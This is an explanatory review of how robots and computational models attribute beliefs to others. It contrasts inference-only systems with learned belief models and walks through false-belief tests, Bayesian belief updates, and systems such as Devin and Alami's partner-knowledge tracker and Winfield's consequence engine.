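# Which robots and programs infer others' mental states, and which learn their beliefs

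## What it means to infer a belief and what it means to learn one

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and use these to predict what others will do. Someone who watches a colleague pat her pockets at a locked door infers that she wants to get in and thinks she has the key with her, although neither the wish nor the thought is visible. David Premack and Guy Woodruff first used the term in 1978, when they asked whether chimpanzees have it. Psychologists have since studied theory of mind in children, healthy adults and people with autism, as Langley and colleagues recount in *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning at the Interface of Cognitive Science* (2022).

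Roboticists became interested in theory of mind because people act on their beliefs, which may be false, and a robot that shares a room with people has to anticipate what they will do. Jung (2026), in *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics*, traces the first systematic attempt at it to a 2002 paper by Brian Scassellati on a humanoid robot. By 2018, the journal *Science Robotics* listed theory of mind among the field's grand challenges.

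Some engineers specify in advance how a person's beliefs and wishes lead to actions, and the robot uses that model to interpret what it sees. Others have a program learn to predict people or simulated agents from records of their behaviour, and a few train the program to state what the other agent believes. *Learning mental states estimation through self-observation* (Bianco, Rigato and colleagues, 2024) sorts 17 robots and computational models along these lines. Its table is a good introduction to the field, but it combines two questions that are better treated separately.

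### The mug in the cupboard

A woman puts a mug in a kitchen cupboard and leaves the room. While she is out, her flatmate moves the mug to the dishwasher. A robot has watched this, and when she comes back it must predict where she will look for the mug.

The right answer is the cupboard. She is the actor, the agent whose behaviour the robot must predict, and the robot is the observer. She holds a false belief, one that does not match the world, and the robot has to predict her action from that belief even though its own belief is correct.

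Psychologists call this a false-belief test. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner devised the original in 1983. In the best-known version, Sally leaves her toy in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) lists the three questions the experimenter then asks the child: where Sally will look, where the toy really is, and where it was at the beginning. The last two are controls. A child who didn't notice the move would also answer "the basket" to the first question, but would get the second one wrong.

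According to Langley and colleagues, children begin to understand false beliefs at three or four, and the ability becomes stable only at five or six. Researchers disagree about whether infants have some form of it. Bianco and colleagues list 16 studies of infants between 6 and 25 months old that seem to show it, mostly through where the infants look and for how long. Sceptics reply that memory, attention or a simple rule about behaviour could produce the same looks.

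The sceptics' point also applies to machines. A robot with the single rule "people look where they last put things" passes the mug test, even though the rule doesn't involve belief. A second trial in which the woman watches the move through a glass door would expose this, because the rule would then give the wrong answer. Atsushi Senju and colleagues ran an experiment of this sort with 18-month-olds in 2011. Some of the infants had first experienced an opaque blindfold, and others a trick blindfold that one can see through. When an actor then wore a blindfold, only the infants used to the opaque one expected her to act on a false belief. *A Review of Theory of Mind and Robotics* (Hellou, Vinanzi and Cangelosi, 2025) describes a version in which two small humanoid robots played the actor and the participant.

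A programmer can change the rule to "people look where they last *saw* things." Each such patch brings the rule closer to a running record of what the person has and has not witnessed, and at some point the difference between that record and a belief attributed to her stops mattering. A robot's answers alone do not show whether it has passed that point, so one also has to look at how its makers built it.

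Jung has a more basic complaint about the test. The child watches as an uninvolved outsider, and researchers who took this as their model came to treat all social understanding as the decoding of hidden states. Jung argues that two people who greet each other in a corridor settle what the gesture means by responding to one another. That may well be right about greetings, but the objection is weakest in cases like the mug, where the woman is out of the room when it matters and there is no exchange to take part in. Jung does not propose dropping theory of mind altogether. In *Theory of mind in robots and intelligent systems*, Gurney, Hughes and colleagues (2025) point out a different limitation, that current AI systems mostly reason about minds when someone tells them to. The robot in the kitchen answers a question. It would be harder for it to work out unprompted that the woman was about to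 open the wrong door, and tell her.

### Goals, beliefs and the update of a belief

A goal is a state of affairs that an actor is trying to bring about, such as having the mug in her hand. A belief is what she takes the world to be like. Her behaviour depends on both, so it is hard to infer either one from what she does. If she walks to the cupboard, she may want the mug and think it is there, or she may want the biscuits that really are there. Many different desires fit the same behaviour, which *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) calls a major bottleneck for programs that try to infer what people want by watching them.

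The standard mathematics for an agent that must act without seeing everything is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Whoever sets one up has to specify

- the possible states of the world (where the mug is, where the woman stands);
- the actions open to the agent, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another;
- the reward for each action in each state;
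- the observations that the agent can receive, and how probable each is in each state.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. An agent that can see the whole state needs no observation model, and the problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process. Many experiments in this field use either the fully or the partially observable version in a gridworld, a simulated floor of square cells where agents move and look for objects.

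In a POMDP the agent never has the state itself. It keeps a belief, here a list of probabilities, one for each possible state and adding up to one, and it chooses the actions that promise the most reward given that list. Each observation changes the list by Bayes' rule:

*new belief in a place = (probability of the observation if the mug is there × old belief in that place) ÷ (the sum of these products over all places)*

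In symbols, b′(y) ∝ P(o | x, y) b(y), where y is a state of the world, x is where the agent stands and o is what it observes. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", since the formula omits the division. The formula holds while the mug stays put. If things may move between observations, the agent first has to adjust its old belief to account for that.

A guest wants the mug but has no idea where it is. It could be in the cupboard, in the dishwasher, on the table or on the shelf, so the guest gives each place a probability of 1/4. The guest then looks at the table and sees that it is empty. That observation has probability 0 if the mug is on the table and 1 if it is anywhere else. Multiplying each place's starting probability by the probability of the observation gives 0 for the table and 1/4 for each other place. Dividing these products by their sum, 3/4, gives the new belief, which is 0 for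 the table and 1/3 for each other place. If the guest only glances and would miss a mug on the table one time in ten, the table's product is 0.025, the sum is 0.775, and the new belief is about 0.03 for the table and 0.32 for each other place.

The woman who put the mug away starts from a different list, perhaps 0.97 for the cupboard and 0.01 for each of the other three places. Her list doesn't change while she is out of the kitchen, because she sees nothing that happens there. The robot saw the move, so it assigns probability 1 to the dishwasher. To pass the test, the robot needs both lists and must predict her action from hers. Once she opens the cupboard and finds it empty, her list changes to 0 for the cupboard and 1/3 for each of the other places, and she starts to search much as the guest would.

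In these terms, to infer her belief is to work out her list from what she has seen, or from what she does, using a model of how people see and act. To learn to attribute beliefs is to acquire that model from examples. In the most direct form, a programmer shows a neural network many records of behaviour, each with a belief label that states what the actor believed at that moment. Training adjusts the network until the output of its belief head, the part that estimates the belief, comes close to the labels. The trained network still infers a belief each time someone uses it, by applying the model it learned.

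### Seventeen systems in three classes

Bianco and colleagues made their table to contrast other systems with their own proposal, a network that learns to attribute beliefs from records of an agent's own beliefs. The table has 17 rows and three columns. Each row identifies a system by the names of the people who built it, and the short descriptions below were added for this report.

| System | In brief | Infers others' mental states | Learns others' mental states except beliefs | Explicitly learns others' beliefs |
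|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devin and Alami (2016) | Robot that tracks what its partner knows of a shared plan | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Görür et al. (2017) | Robot that estimates which step of a joint task its partner is at | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Hiatt et al. (2011) | Robot that explains a teammate's odd actions by differences in knowledge | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Demiris and Khadhouri (2006) | Robot that recognises actions by means of its own controllers | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ |
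| Winfield (2018) | Robot with an internal simulation of itself and others | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Baker et al. (2017) | Bayesian model that works back from a walker's path to beliefs and desires | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Hamlin et al. (2013) | Bayesian model of how infants judge those who help or hinder | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Patacchiola and Cangelosi (2016) | Bayesian model of whom to trust | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Asakura and Inui (2016) | Bayesian model of children's answers in false-belief tests | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ |
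| Ramirez and Geffner (2011) | Program that recognises the goal of a POMDP agent | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Kominis and Geffner (2015, 2017) | Planner for several agents with beliefs about each other's beliefs | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Zeng et al. (2020) | Brain-inspired network for false-belief tests with robots | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Raileanu et al. (2018) | Game-playing agent that estimates another's goal with its own policy | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ |
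| He et al. (2016) | Game-playing network that also learns to predict its opponent | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ |
| Chen et al. (2021) | Network that predicts a robot's behaviour from images | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ |
| Nguyen and Gonzalez (2022) | Cognitive model that observes agents in a gridworld | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Rabinowitz et al. (2018) | ToMnet, a network that predicts agents' actions and reported beliefs | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

The ticks divide the systems into three classes. Twelve systems have a tick only in the first column and can fairly be called *inference only*. Three learn to predict others' goals or actions but were not trained to represent what others believe, so they fall under *learning without beliefs*. The remaining two, by Nguyen and Gonzalez and by Rabinowitz and colleagues, fall under *explicit belief learning*.

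The table's columns are cumulative, so the last tick in a row determines how that system is classified. Every system in the table infers, so the first column doesn't distinguish them. Every system that learns beliefs also learns something else about the other agent.

An earlier version of the 2024 table shows how much the classification depends on how the headings are read. It appears in Bianco's doctoral thesis, *Theory of mind across biological and artificial embodiment* (2022), and also has 17 rows, 15 of them the same. The other two, which the 2024 table omits, are robots from 2009, one by Cynthia Breazeal and colleagues and one by William Kennedy and colleagues. The thesis classes both as learning beliefs, but Bianco describes them as estimating a partner's beliefs largely by taking the partner's point of view and running their own processes from there. Kennedy's robot does store the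 results for later use, which is a kind of learning. Breazeal's reuses what it already has. If that counted as learning, the robot by Hiatt and colleagues, which simulates teammates with different knowledge, could arguably be in the same class.

The thesis is also more explicit about the largest class, which its heading describes as inferring and representing mental states "including beliefs", without autonomous learning. A cross in the last column of the table therefore means that a system did not learn a notion of belief, though it may still have one.

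### Two questions in one table

Designers wrote the model of the other agent in some of these systems, and a program learned it from data in others. Both groups include models that have a variable for the other agent's belief and models that don't.

| | A variable for the other's belief | No such variable |
|---|---|---|
| **Designers wrote the model** | Baker et al. (2017) | Demiris and Khadhouri (2006) |
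| **A program learned the model** | Rabinowitz et al. (2018) | He et al. (2016) |

Chris Baker and colleagues used inverse planning: they gave their program a complete POMDP of the actor, including beliefs and desires, and it computes which beliefs and desires would make the observed path sensible. Yiannis Demiris and Bassam Khadhouri's robot recognises a demonstrator's action with the same machinery it uses to act, and it has no place to store what the demonstrator thinks. He He and colleagues trained a network on an opponent's actions and on whether the opponent was playing offensively or defensively. Their games were fully observable, so a variable for belief would have duplicated the state of the game. In one experiment, Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues trained ToMnet on what artificial agents would report about the world if asked.

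In the mug example, the "inference only" class looks less uniform than the table suggests. A model like Baker's has what it needs to answer "the cupboard". A robot like Demiris and Khadhouri's could recognise a reach for the cupboard door once the arm was moving, but it couldn't represent that the woman had missed the mug being moved. On this test, Baker's model has more in common with ToMnet, at the other end of the table, than with Demiris and Khadhouri's robot, which is next to it.

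Neither question always has a clear answer. Designers can set a model's structure and let it learn the numbers from experience. Hellou and colleagues describe a robot, a later relative of Patacchiola and Cangelosi's, whose makers supplied its Bayesian network (a diagram of variables linked by probabilities). The robot then learned how far to trust each informant from its dealings with that informant. Mao and colleagues note that many neural networks represent a person's mental state as a hidden vector, a list of internal numbers without fixed meanings. Such a vector may well contain information about beliefs, but it seems best to say that a system has a variable for belief only if its design or training ties some quantity to what the other agent believes, so that one can read that quantity and check it.

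Both ways of getting a model have drawbacks. Bianco and colleagues object that Baker's approach requires the observer to have the same POMDP that the actor uses, which is a demanding requirement for a robot among strangers, and that running such a model backwards can take heavy computation. Learning a model can take a lot of data. Mao and colleagues cite the psychologist Julian Jara-Ettinger's calculation that ToMnet needed 32 million samples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old, and that an infant learning the same way would need about 175,000 labelled demonstrations a day.

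For a long time, robot designers usually chose a written model that includes beliefs. In *Functional advantages of an adaptive Theory of Mind for robotics*, Bianco and Ognibene (2019) compared seven architectures for robots that interact with people. They found that designers often built in false-belief tracking but less often gave the robot a theory of mind that supports learning.

### Other ways to divide the field

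Reviewers have also divided these systems in other ways. Mao and colleagues sort them by mental state (beliefs, desires or intentions). Hellou and colleagues sort them by method, into probabilistic models, deep learning and reinforcement learning (training by reward), and hybrids. Their groups don't match those in the table. They put Zeng's brain-inspired network, which Bianco and colleagues count as inference only, with ToMnet among the data-driven models, and they class Baker's model as a hybrid because it combines a POMDP with Bayesian inference. Sorting by method helps an engineer choose a tool, but it doesn't show whether the tool keeps track of what anyone believes.

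In June 2026, Cuzzolin proposed a two-layer definition of machine theory of mind. A model *m* takes an environment and returns "insights" about an agent in it, such as the agent's intention, next decision or emotional state. A process *f* takes an agent in an environment and returns a model *m* of that agent. Machine theory of mind is the problem of learning *f*. In the kitchen example, *f* would produce a model of this particular woman, and that model would return "she will look in the cupboard". The input has to include the room's recent history, which Cuzzolin allows for, because a snapshot taken after the move would not show what she missed.

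Eight principles accompany the definition. The observer should keep updating its models throughout its life, start from a simulation of itself when it has no other evidence, and learn by both watching and interacting. It should combine simulation with hypothesis testing, actively look for evidence that resolves doubt, and handle beliefs about beliefs. It should also produce many kinds of output and represent how uncertain they are.

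Cuzzolin's definition requires a system to learn its model of the other and to keep learning it, so a system whose designers supplied a finished *m* doesn't qualify, however well it handles the mug. The definition doesn't require the system to infer beliefs. Belief is only one of many possible insights, and Cuzzolin deliberately leaves open which ones a system has to deliver, so a network that predicted intentions and never represented a belief could satisfy the formula. The definition is one researcher's proposal, and it is demanding. According to Cuzzolin's own review, work on machine theory of mind generally fails the requirement of lifelong learning.

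Cuzzolin also raises a difficulty for explicit belief learning. An observer can check its predictions of behaviour against what people then do, but training it on humans' "true" mental states is hard to imagine, because in realistic settings nobody has that information. Rabinowitz and colleagues avoided this problem by observing artificial agents with explicit belief states, which the experimenters could use as labels. There is no such record for the woman in the kitchen, but one can ask her where she thinks the mug is and use her report as the label.

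## Robots that keep a written record of what their partner knows

The robot in the table's first row, by Sandra Devin and Rachid Alami, would handle the moved mug by keeping two lists of facts, one for itself and one for its human partner. It changes the partner's list only when she could have seen something or when someone tells her. Devin and Alami presented the system in 2016, and *Decisional issues during Human-Robot Joint Action* (Devin, 2017) sets out its rules in full. Devin and Alami wanted a robot that carries out a shared plan with a person and speaks only when a gap in her knowledge would interfere with the plan.

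### What the record contains

The record has four parts: the goal the robot attributes to its partner, the goal she attributes to the robot, the state of the world as she knows it, and the state of the shared plan as she knows it. The robot uses its simplest rules for goals. Once it starts on a goal, it assumes that everyone with a part in the task shares that goal, and that anyone who can see the robot knows what it is trying to do.

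A program tracks the state of the world by continuously computing, from the geometry of the room, what each person can see and reach and how the visible objects are arranged, such as whether a book is on a shelf. The robot adds each of these facts to the list of what its partner knows when she can see it. Some facts can't be seen, such as whether an opaque bottle is full. The robot records that she knows one of these only if she performed the action that made it true, watched someone else perform it, or heard about it.

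The shared plan is a set of actions, some of which have to come before others. The robot files each action as done, in progress, possible now or due later, once for itself and once for the partner. These rules govern the partner's file:

- An action is in progress for her if she is performing it or can see whoever is.
- It counts as done if she can see that person when it ends. It also counts as done if she knew it was due or under way and can now see its effects, or if she knew it was under way and sees that the person has stopped.
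- It becomes possible once she knows that its preconditions hold and that the actions before it are done.

The robot bases its record on what its partner could see, and assumes that she noticed it. It doesn't infer a belief about the mug from her steps towards a cupboard, or use its own decision-making to simulate hers, as some other robots do. It takes her behaviour into account only when she should act, isn't busy and still does nothing. The robot then accepts that its record may be wrong and asks her to do the action. If that fails too, it looks for a plan without that action.

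The robot speaks when a difference between the two files affects the task. It tells her when the goal has been reached or has to be abandoned. If she has something to do but doesn't know she can start, it first checks whether she missed a finished action, then whether she lacks a fact about the world, because telling her about the action often gives her the fact too. It corrects her if she wrongly thinks an action is due, and it announces its own next action if she isn't expecting it.

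### One absence and return

In Devin's example, a robot and its partner have to remove three books from a table, sweep it and put the books back. Only the robot can reach the grey book, only the partner can reach the blue one, and both can reach the white one. Only the robot can sweep.

The robot picks up the grey book while the partner puts the blue one on a shelf and leaves the room. Moving the white book was her job in the plan, so the robot finishes its own move and waits. When she doesn't come back in time, it makes a new plan in which it moves the white book itself. It moves the book and sweeps the table before she returns.

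| Moment | Done, in the robot's own file | Done, in the file it keeps for her |
|---|---|---|
| She leaves | Blue book moved | Blue book moved |
| The robot has swept | All three books moved, table swept | Blue book moved |
| She comes back and looks | All three books moved, table swept | All three books moved |
| The robot speaks | All three books moved, table swept | All three books moved, table swept |

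The partner can see the grey and white books on the shelf, so the robot doesn't mention them. Devin treats the result of sweeping as invisible. The robot finds that the partner's next job, putting the blue book back, is not among the actions she thinks possible. It traces this to the sweeping and tells her about it.

The rules also assume that both partners always have the same plan and differ only in which actions they think are done. So when the robot replans while she is out of the room, it also adds the new plan to its record of what she knows. That record then lists "robot moves white book" as the next step, although she doesn't know about the plan. This does no harm here because she sees the book when she returns. If the new plan had given her a different job, the robot would have discovered that she didn't know about it only when she failed to start.

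Devin tested the method in 100 simulated runs, in which the partner left and returned at random times and could not see or hear anything while away. She counted the facts that the robot told the partner. In the book task, it gave an average of 0.94 facts per run, compared with 2.14 for a robot that reports every action the partner missed and 3.72 for one that reports everything it does. In a second task, the two had to scan coloured objects and drop them into boxes where nobody could see them. The averages there were 0.41, 2.61 and 10, in the same order. The simulated partner only carried out the actions planned for it, so the runs don't show whether the record matches what a real person believes.

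### What the designers supplied

Designers wrote the actions with their preconditions and effects. They also decided which facts are visible and how seeing an action changes what someone knows, so nothing in this record is learned. The robot is given its goal and works out a plan from the designers' descriptions.

The geometric part should carry over to new objects fairly easily, since a mug in a cupboard is much like a book on a shelf. The robot would keep "the mug is in the cupboard" on the woman's list while recording on its own list that the mug is in the dishwasher, and it would tell her if the plan required her to fetch the mug. Making tea would be harder if nobody had described the task to the robot. The robot counts a goal as failed when it can't find a plan for it, and it wouldn't find one without a "pour water" action. If the woman made the tea herself, the robot could register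 that the kettle had moved, but it would have no entry for "the tea has sugar in it", so it couldn't represent that she was wrong about the sugar.

Bianco and colleagues are therefore right to class the system as inference only, though it has an explicit variable for belief that a programmer can read. The entries are plain facts without probabilities, so the system cannot represent a partner who half remembers where she put the mug.

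### A partner whose intentions are uncertain

In *Toward Integrating Theory of Mind into Adaptive Decision-Making of Social Robots* (2017), Görür, Rosman and colleagues took inspiration from Devin and Alami's work but criticized it for assuming that the person is committed to the goal, and for updating her beliefs by fixed rules from observations treated as complete. A person who looks at a TV remote may want it, or may be looking past it at her glasses. She may also want the remote but not want a robot to fetch it.

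Their robot uses a hidden Markov model to track each action the person might be performing. Such a model assumes that a hidden process moves between states with certain probabilities, and that each state makes some observations more likely than others, so a program can infer the probable states from the observations. The states here are *not ready*, *ready*, *in progress*, *help needed*, *aborted* and *done*. At each step the robot observes whether the action's preconditions are met, whether the person's movements are relevant to the action, whether its effects have appeared, and whether she approves or disapproves of what the robot just did.

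In their example, the preconditions are never met. The model's estimate starts at *not ready* and changes to *in progress* when the person does something relevant. Two steps later it becomes *help needed*, and the robot offers help. When she refuses and stops doing anything relevant, the estimate becomes *aborted*, and the robot concludes that she never meant to do this. A second component, a POMDP, uses these estimates as observations to decide when an offer is worth the risk of annoying her.

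The estimator found the right state 94% of the time on sequences that the model itself had generated. Görür and colleagues acknowledge that this shows consistency, and they left tests on human data for later. The design also tracks less about belief than Devin's does. In their example, the POMDP has states for a person who knows where an object is and for one who doesn't, but none for a person with a false belief, such as the woman who confidently expects the mug in the cupboard.

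### Planning around a false belief

Devin and Alami's robot detects a gap in its partner's knowledge only after the gap arises. Favier, Shekhar and Alami (2022), in *Robust Planning for Human-Robot Joint Tasks*, made the robot track its partner's knowledge during planning, so that it can foresee the gap. The planner they extended assumed that everyone knows about every action, wherever they are. Their version estimates what the person will be able to observe and adds a message to the plan where a difference in beliefs would disrupt the task.

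In *Anticipating False Beliefs and Planning Pertinent Reactions in Human-Aware Task Planning*, Favier, Shekhar and Alami (2023) use the example of a robot and a person cooking pasta. The robot turns on the stove, the person fetches the pasta from the next room, and either of them may salt the water. When she returns, she can see that the stove is on but not whether the water is salted, so if the robot salted it while she was out, she may well salt it again. Their robot can prevent this by telling her about the salt or by waiting to add it until she is back to watch. If it has also wiped the counter, which is outside the shared task, it doesn't tell her.

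The planner updates its record of the person's beliefs based on the actions she witnesses and the state of the room she is in. Favier (2023), in *Task Planning for a Collaborative Robot*, lists the Sally and Anne test among the tasks this method solves. Because the robot can't give the person orders, its plan is a tree with a branch for each choice she might make, such as salting first or fetching the pasta first. The method makes more work for designers, who have to write a model of the person's tasks as well as the robot's.

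This planner represents only what the person believes about the world. Filippos Kominis and Hector Geffner's planner, published in 2015 and 2017, also represents beliefs about beliefs. It starts with a set of possible states of the world and records which of them each agent can rule out after looking at something. If the flatmate sees the woman look into the cupboard, he knows that she knows whether the mug is there, even if he doesn't know himself. A plan can include a step whose only purpose is to change what one agent knows about another's knowledge. The 2015 version assumes that all agents know which physical actions have taken place and that only what they learn by looking is private, so it can't represent a mug being moved without someone's knowledge. In the 2017 version, agents plan as they act, each from its own point of view, and can question and inform one another.

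Nested beliefs are harder to use with people. Favier and colleagues note that a related framework, by Shvo, Klassen and McIlraith (2022), takes the agents' plans and nested beliefs as given and treats the agents as controllable. Work on the problem continues at Alami's laboratory, LAAS-CNRS in Toulouse, which lists a June 2026 workshop paper by Gabriele Sartor and Alami on a planner that reasons about knowledge and expectations for robots working with people.

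### Whether people believe the robot

Under Devin's rules, the robot immediately records whatever it tells its partner as something she knows. Two experiments with people are relevant to that assumption.

Angelopoulos, Hellou and colleagues (2025), in *Robot, Did You Read My Mind?*, adapted Baker's Bayesian model for a simulated robot that tidies away a ball and a teddy bear. This model does take the user's behaviour into account. In one test case, the robot reports that someone has swapped the toys, and the user sends it to the other location. The model then updates its estimate of her belief to match the toys' real positions. In the other case, she ignores the report and tells the robot to pick up what is in front of it. The model keeps attributing the false belief to her until she sees the robot carrying the wrong toy.

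They then ran an online study with 110 people. Participants saw where the toys were, then fog covered the scene and the toys changed places. Each person met one of four robots, which considered the person's beliefs and wishes, only the beliefs, only the wishes, or neither. A transparency score combined participants' ratings of how well they understood the robot, how well they could predict it and how far it behaved as expected. Both robots that considered beliefs scored higher than both that didn't (p = 0.008 or lower in each comparison). Adding wishes to beliefs made no significant difference. Participants trusted the beliefs-only robot most, but the difference was significant only in comparison with the robot that considered neither.

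These results are weaker evidence about belief tracking than they seem, because the two robots that considered beliefs were also the only ones that told participants about the swap, using scripted sentences. A robot with no model of anyone's mind, programmed to announce every swap it found, could have said the same thing and might have earned the same ratings.

Largely the same team followed this with an in-person experiment, reported in *Can You Handle The Truth?* (Hellou, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2025). In it, 98 people worked with Pepper, a humanoid robot, to find three coloured balls in boxes. While each participant filled in a questionnaire outside the room, the experimenter switched two of the balls. The robot tried to correct the resulting false belief for 50 participants and went along with it for the other 48. The groups did not differ significantly in trust, in how warm or competent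 they found the robot, or in whether they thought it had considered their beliefs.

Only 8 of the 50 accepted the correction. Some of the others said it had made them suspicious, or that they trusted the experimenter more than the robot. A robot using Devin's rules would have recorded all 50 as knowing where the balls were. The setting probably exaggerates the problem, since people in a psychology experiment have reason to expect tricks, and someone who had worked with the robot for several months might believe it. Even so, a record of what a person has heard is a poor guide to what she believes unless it also includes whether she accepted what she heard.

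### Jung's objection and a defence

Jung's objection to the false-belief test is part of a wider argument against designing robots around hidden mental states. Jung argues that this approach assumes that people's mental states give their behaviour its meaning, which a passive observer can then read. Jung draws instead on conversation analysis, the close study of how people take turns and respond to each other, and wants robots to learn to keep an interaction going and to repair it when it breaks down. Jung predicts that robots that rely on inferring mental states will reach a plateau in the social situations they can handle.

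A defender of the systems above can answer that this assumption hardly describes them. Devin's robot works out that its partner missed the sweeping from where she was, not by decoding her behaviour. These robots aren't always passive observers, either. Görür's robot offers help and treats a refusal as evidence that it misread the person, which is close to Jung's own advice to treat behaviour as a hypothesis.

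The autonomous car in Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues' 2016 work estimates what a human driver wants, but not what the driver believes. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe the work as learning a human's reward function, which represents what the driver wants, to predict the human's next action. Jung also cites this work, as a case of modelling social dynamics instead of internal states, but the example does not fit well because what a driver wants is an internal state.

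The objection has more force when the robot speaks. Pepper correctly estimated what its participants believed, but 42 of 50 rejected its correction. It had no way to respond to their doubt, for instance by explaining who had moved the balls and when, as some participants suggested. Jung wants robots to learn this sort of repair. He concedes that systems built around interaction are so far limited to particular tasks, such as changing lanes or handing over an object, and regards robots that use a language model to suggest a plausible next action as only a partial example. Even a robot that was very good at repair would need some record of who was in the room when it swept the table.

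## Robots that use a model of themselves to understand others

Devin and Alami's robot uses rules about what people see and know to keep track of its partner. A robot can also take the program that chooses its own actions and run it from another agent's position to predict what that agent will do. Psychologists draw a similar distinction when explaining how people understand each other. According to *theory theory*, people apply innate or learned rules about how minds work. According to *simulation theory*, they put themselves in the other person's place and use their own minds to work out what they would do. Winfield (2018), in *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind*, builds on simulation theory because engineers already know how to put a simulator inside a robot. He takes no side on which theory is true of people.

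### An internal simulator

Alan Winfield's robots have an ordinary controller, which can steer them unaided, and a second program, the consequence engine, which runs alongside it. The engine contains a simulator with a copy of the robot's controller and a model of the surroundings, including other agents. It works in a loop:

1. A tracker locates the robot, the other agents and the obstacles, and the engine sets up the simulator to match.
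2. The controller supplies the actions that the robot could take next.
3. The simulator plays out one of these actions, along with what the other agents would probably do in the meantime.
4. An evaluator scores the consequences for the robot and, in some experiments, for the others.
5. After trying every action, the engine sends its recommendations to the controller. It can rule out an action as unsafe or propose a new one.

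The engine always simulates the robot with the robot's own controller, but it can simulate another agent in two ways. It can use a *ballistic* model, which assumes that the other agent will keep its present speed and direction unless something gets in the way. Or the robot can run the whole engine as if it were the other agent. Only the second method fully implements simulation theory, and all but one of Winfield's experiments with real robots used the ballistic model.

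In the corridor experiment, a small wheeled robot with a consequence engine had to get past five others that simply moved at random and avoided obstacles. It updated its information about nearby robots every half second. It travelled a little further than a robot that only reacted to obstacles, but the chance of another robot coming within its safety radius fell to zero.

Winfield then had two robots with engines approach each other. They passed smoothly in four of five runs. In the other run, each predicted that the other would go straight on, so both turned into the same path and briefly dodged back and forth, as people do when they meet on a pavement. Winfield says this arguably demonstrates false beliefs, and each robot was wrong about the other. But the mug test requires a robot to represent another as mistaken, and neither robot did this.

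Another series of experiments used NAO humanoid robots. One played a human walking towards a danger zone. The other had an evaluator that also counted harm to the "human", and over five trials it reliably left its own route to cut the first one off. When two "humans" headed for danger at once, the robot had no rule for choosing between them, and in three of five trials it set off towards one and then switched to the other. The robot was, in Winfield's words, "pathologically indecisive" because its engine re-evaluated the options about once a second.

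One variant comes closer to tracking what another agent knows. The robot calls out "danger!", and if the other agent replies "ok, understood", the robot reclassifies it from "irresponsible" to "responsible" and lets it walk on. This label roughly represents the other agent's awareness, but it has only two values, both written by the designers. It couldn't represent an agent that knew about the danger but was wrong about its location.

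Winfield acknowledges that the robots don't "know about minds", that they neither have emotions nor model them, and that none would pass the tests Premack and Woodruff gave to chimpanzees. The experiments weren't designed as work on theory of mind; Winfield noticed the connection afterwards. He still argues that the robots infer simple beliefs, desires and intentions, although these aren't labelled as such in the experiments. The case for intentions is good, because in one experiment a robot worked out another's goal, but the case for beliefs rests mainly on the pavement dance and the two-valued label, and seems weak.

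### Goals and movements

In Vanderelst and Winfield's experiment, the observer robot modelled the other robot exactly as it modelled itself. It watched the other robot, the demonstrator, travel to a spot and then had to imitate it, so it had to decide which parts of the journey mattered. For each goal the demonstrator might have had, the observer simulated how it would reach that goal itself and compared the result with what it had seen.

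The observer simulated a robot whose only goal was to reach the end point. When the demonstrator took a detour although the direct way was open, none of the simulations included the detour, so the observer concluded that it was part of the goal and copied it. When an obstacle had forced the demonstrator to take the detour, the simulation produced it too, so the observer left it out and went straight to the end point. Each condition had three runs.

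Demiris and Khadhouri (2006), in *Hierarchical attentive multiple models for execution and recognition of actions*, applied the same idea to single movements. Each of their robot's controllers pairs an *inverse model* with a *forward model*. The inverse model takes the current situation and a desired result, such as holding the orange, and returns a motor command. The forward model takes the situation and the command and predicts what will happen. When the robot acts, the controllers compete to decide what it does. When it watches a person, each inverse model receives the person's situation as if it were the robot's own and produces a command, which the robot doesn't carry out. The forward model uses the command to predict the person's next movement, and the robot raises or lowers its confidence in that pair depending on how well the prediction matches what the person does.

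Suppose a person reaches across a table that has an orange and a soda can on it. The pair for "move towards the orange" predicts that the hand will soon be closer to the orange, and the pair for "move towards the can" predicts that it will be closer to the can. After a few moments, one pair's predictions have repeatedly failed, and the robot chooses the pair with the higher confidence. Demiris and Khadhouri also used this arrangement to direct the robot's attention while it watched, and found that this improved performance significantly.

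Demiris and Khadhouri hand-coded the forward models in that experiment as simple rules of motion, as two students, Cannon and Abel, point out in *Hierarchical Attentive Multiple Models for Execution and Recognition of Actions through Training*. Cannon and Abel had a simulated robot learn both kinds of model by trying out movements near a puck. They then recorded 50 runs of a robot approaching and hitting the puck, and the learned models reproduced most of these paths fairly closely. Dearden and Demiris built a robot that learns about its own motor system with no prior knowledge of it, then uses what it has learned to understand a demonstrator. A robot of this kind can therefore learn its model of others by learning about itself, but it learns only how commands move a body.

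All of these methods simulate the other agent in the world as the robot perceives it, which is a problem in the mug example. If a robot saw the flatmate move the mug and then asked itself where it would go for a mug, it would answer "the dishwasher". The simulation gives the right answer only if the robot first replaces its own information with the woman's.

It is also unclear how alike the two agents must be. Winfield's experiments all used robots of the same type, and he warns that a robot able to predict its own behaviour can't necessarily predict anyone else's. But he also quotes Jesse Gray and Cynthia Breazeal, who argue that humans and robots both have bodies that sense and affect the physical world, so a robot can reuse its own mechanisms to model a person's actions and their consequences. This is plausible for reaching and walking but less so for memory, because a robot doesn't forget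 an instruction when distracted, as a person might.

### A partner who may have forgotten

Researchers at the US Naval Research Laboratory gave robots a more human way of thinking. Kennedy and Trafton (2007) had a robot predict how its human teammate would respond to an alarm by simulating how it would respond itself. Hiatt, Harrison and Trafton extended the method to teammates who do something unexpected in *Accommodating Human Variability in Human-Robot Teams through Theory of Mind* (2011). Their robot simulates several versions of the teammate, each with different knowledge or beliefs, to find the most likely cause of the behaviour.

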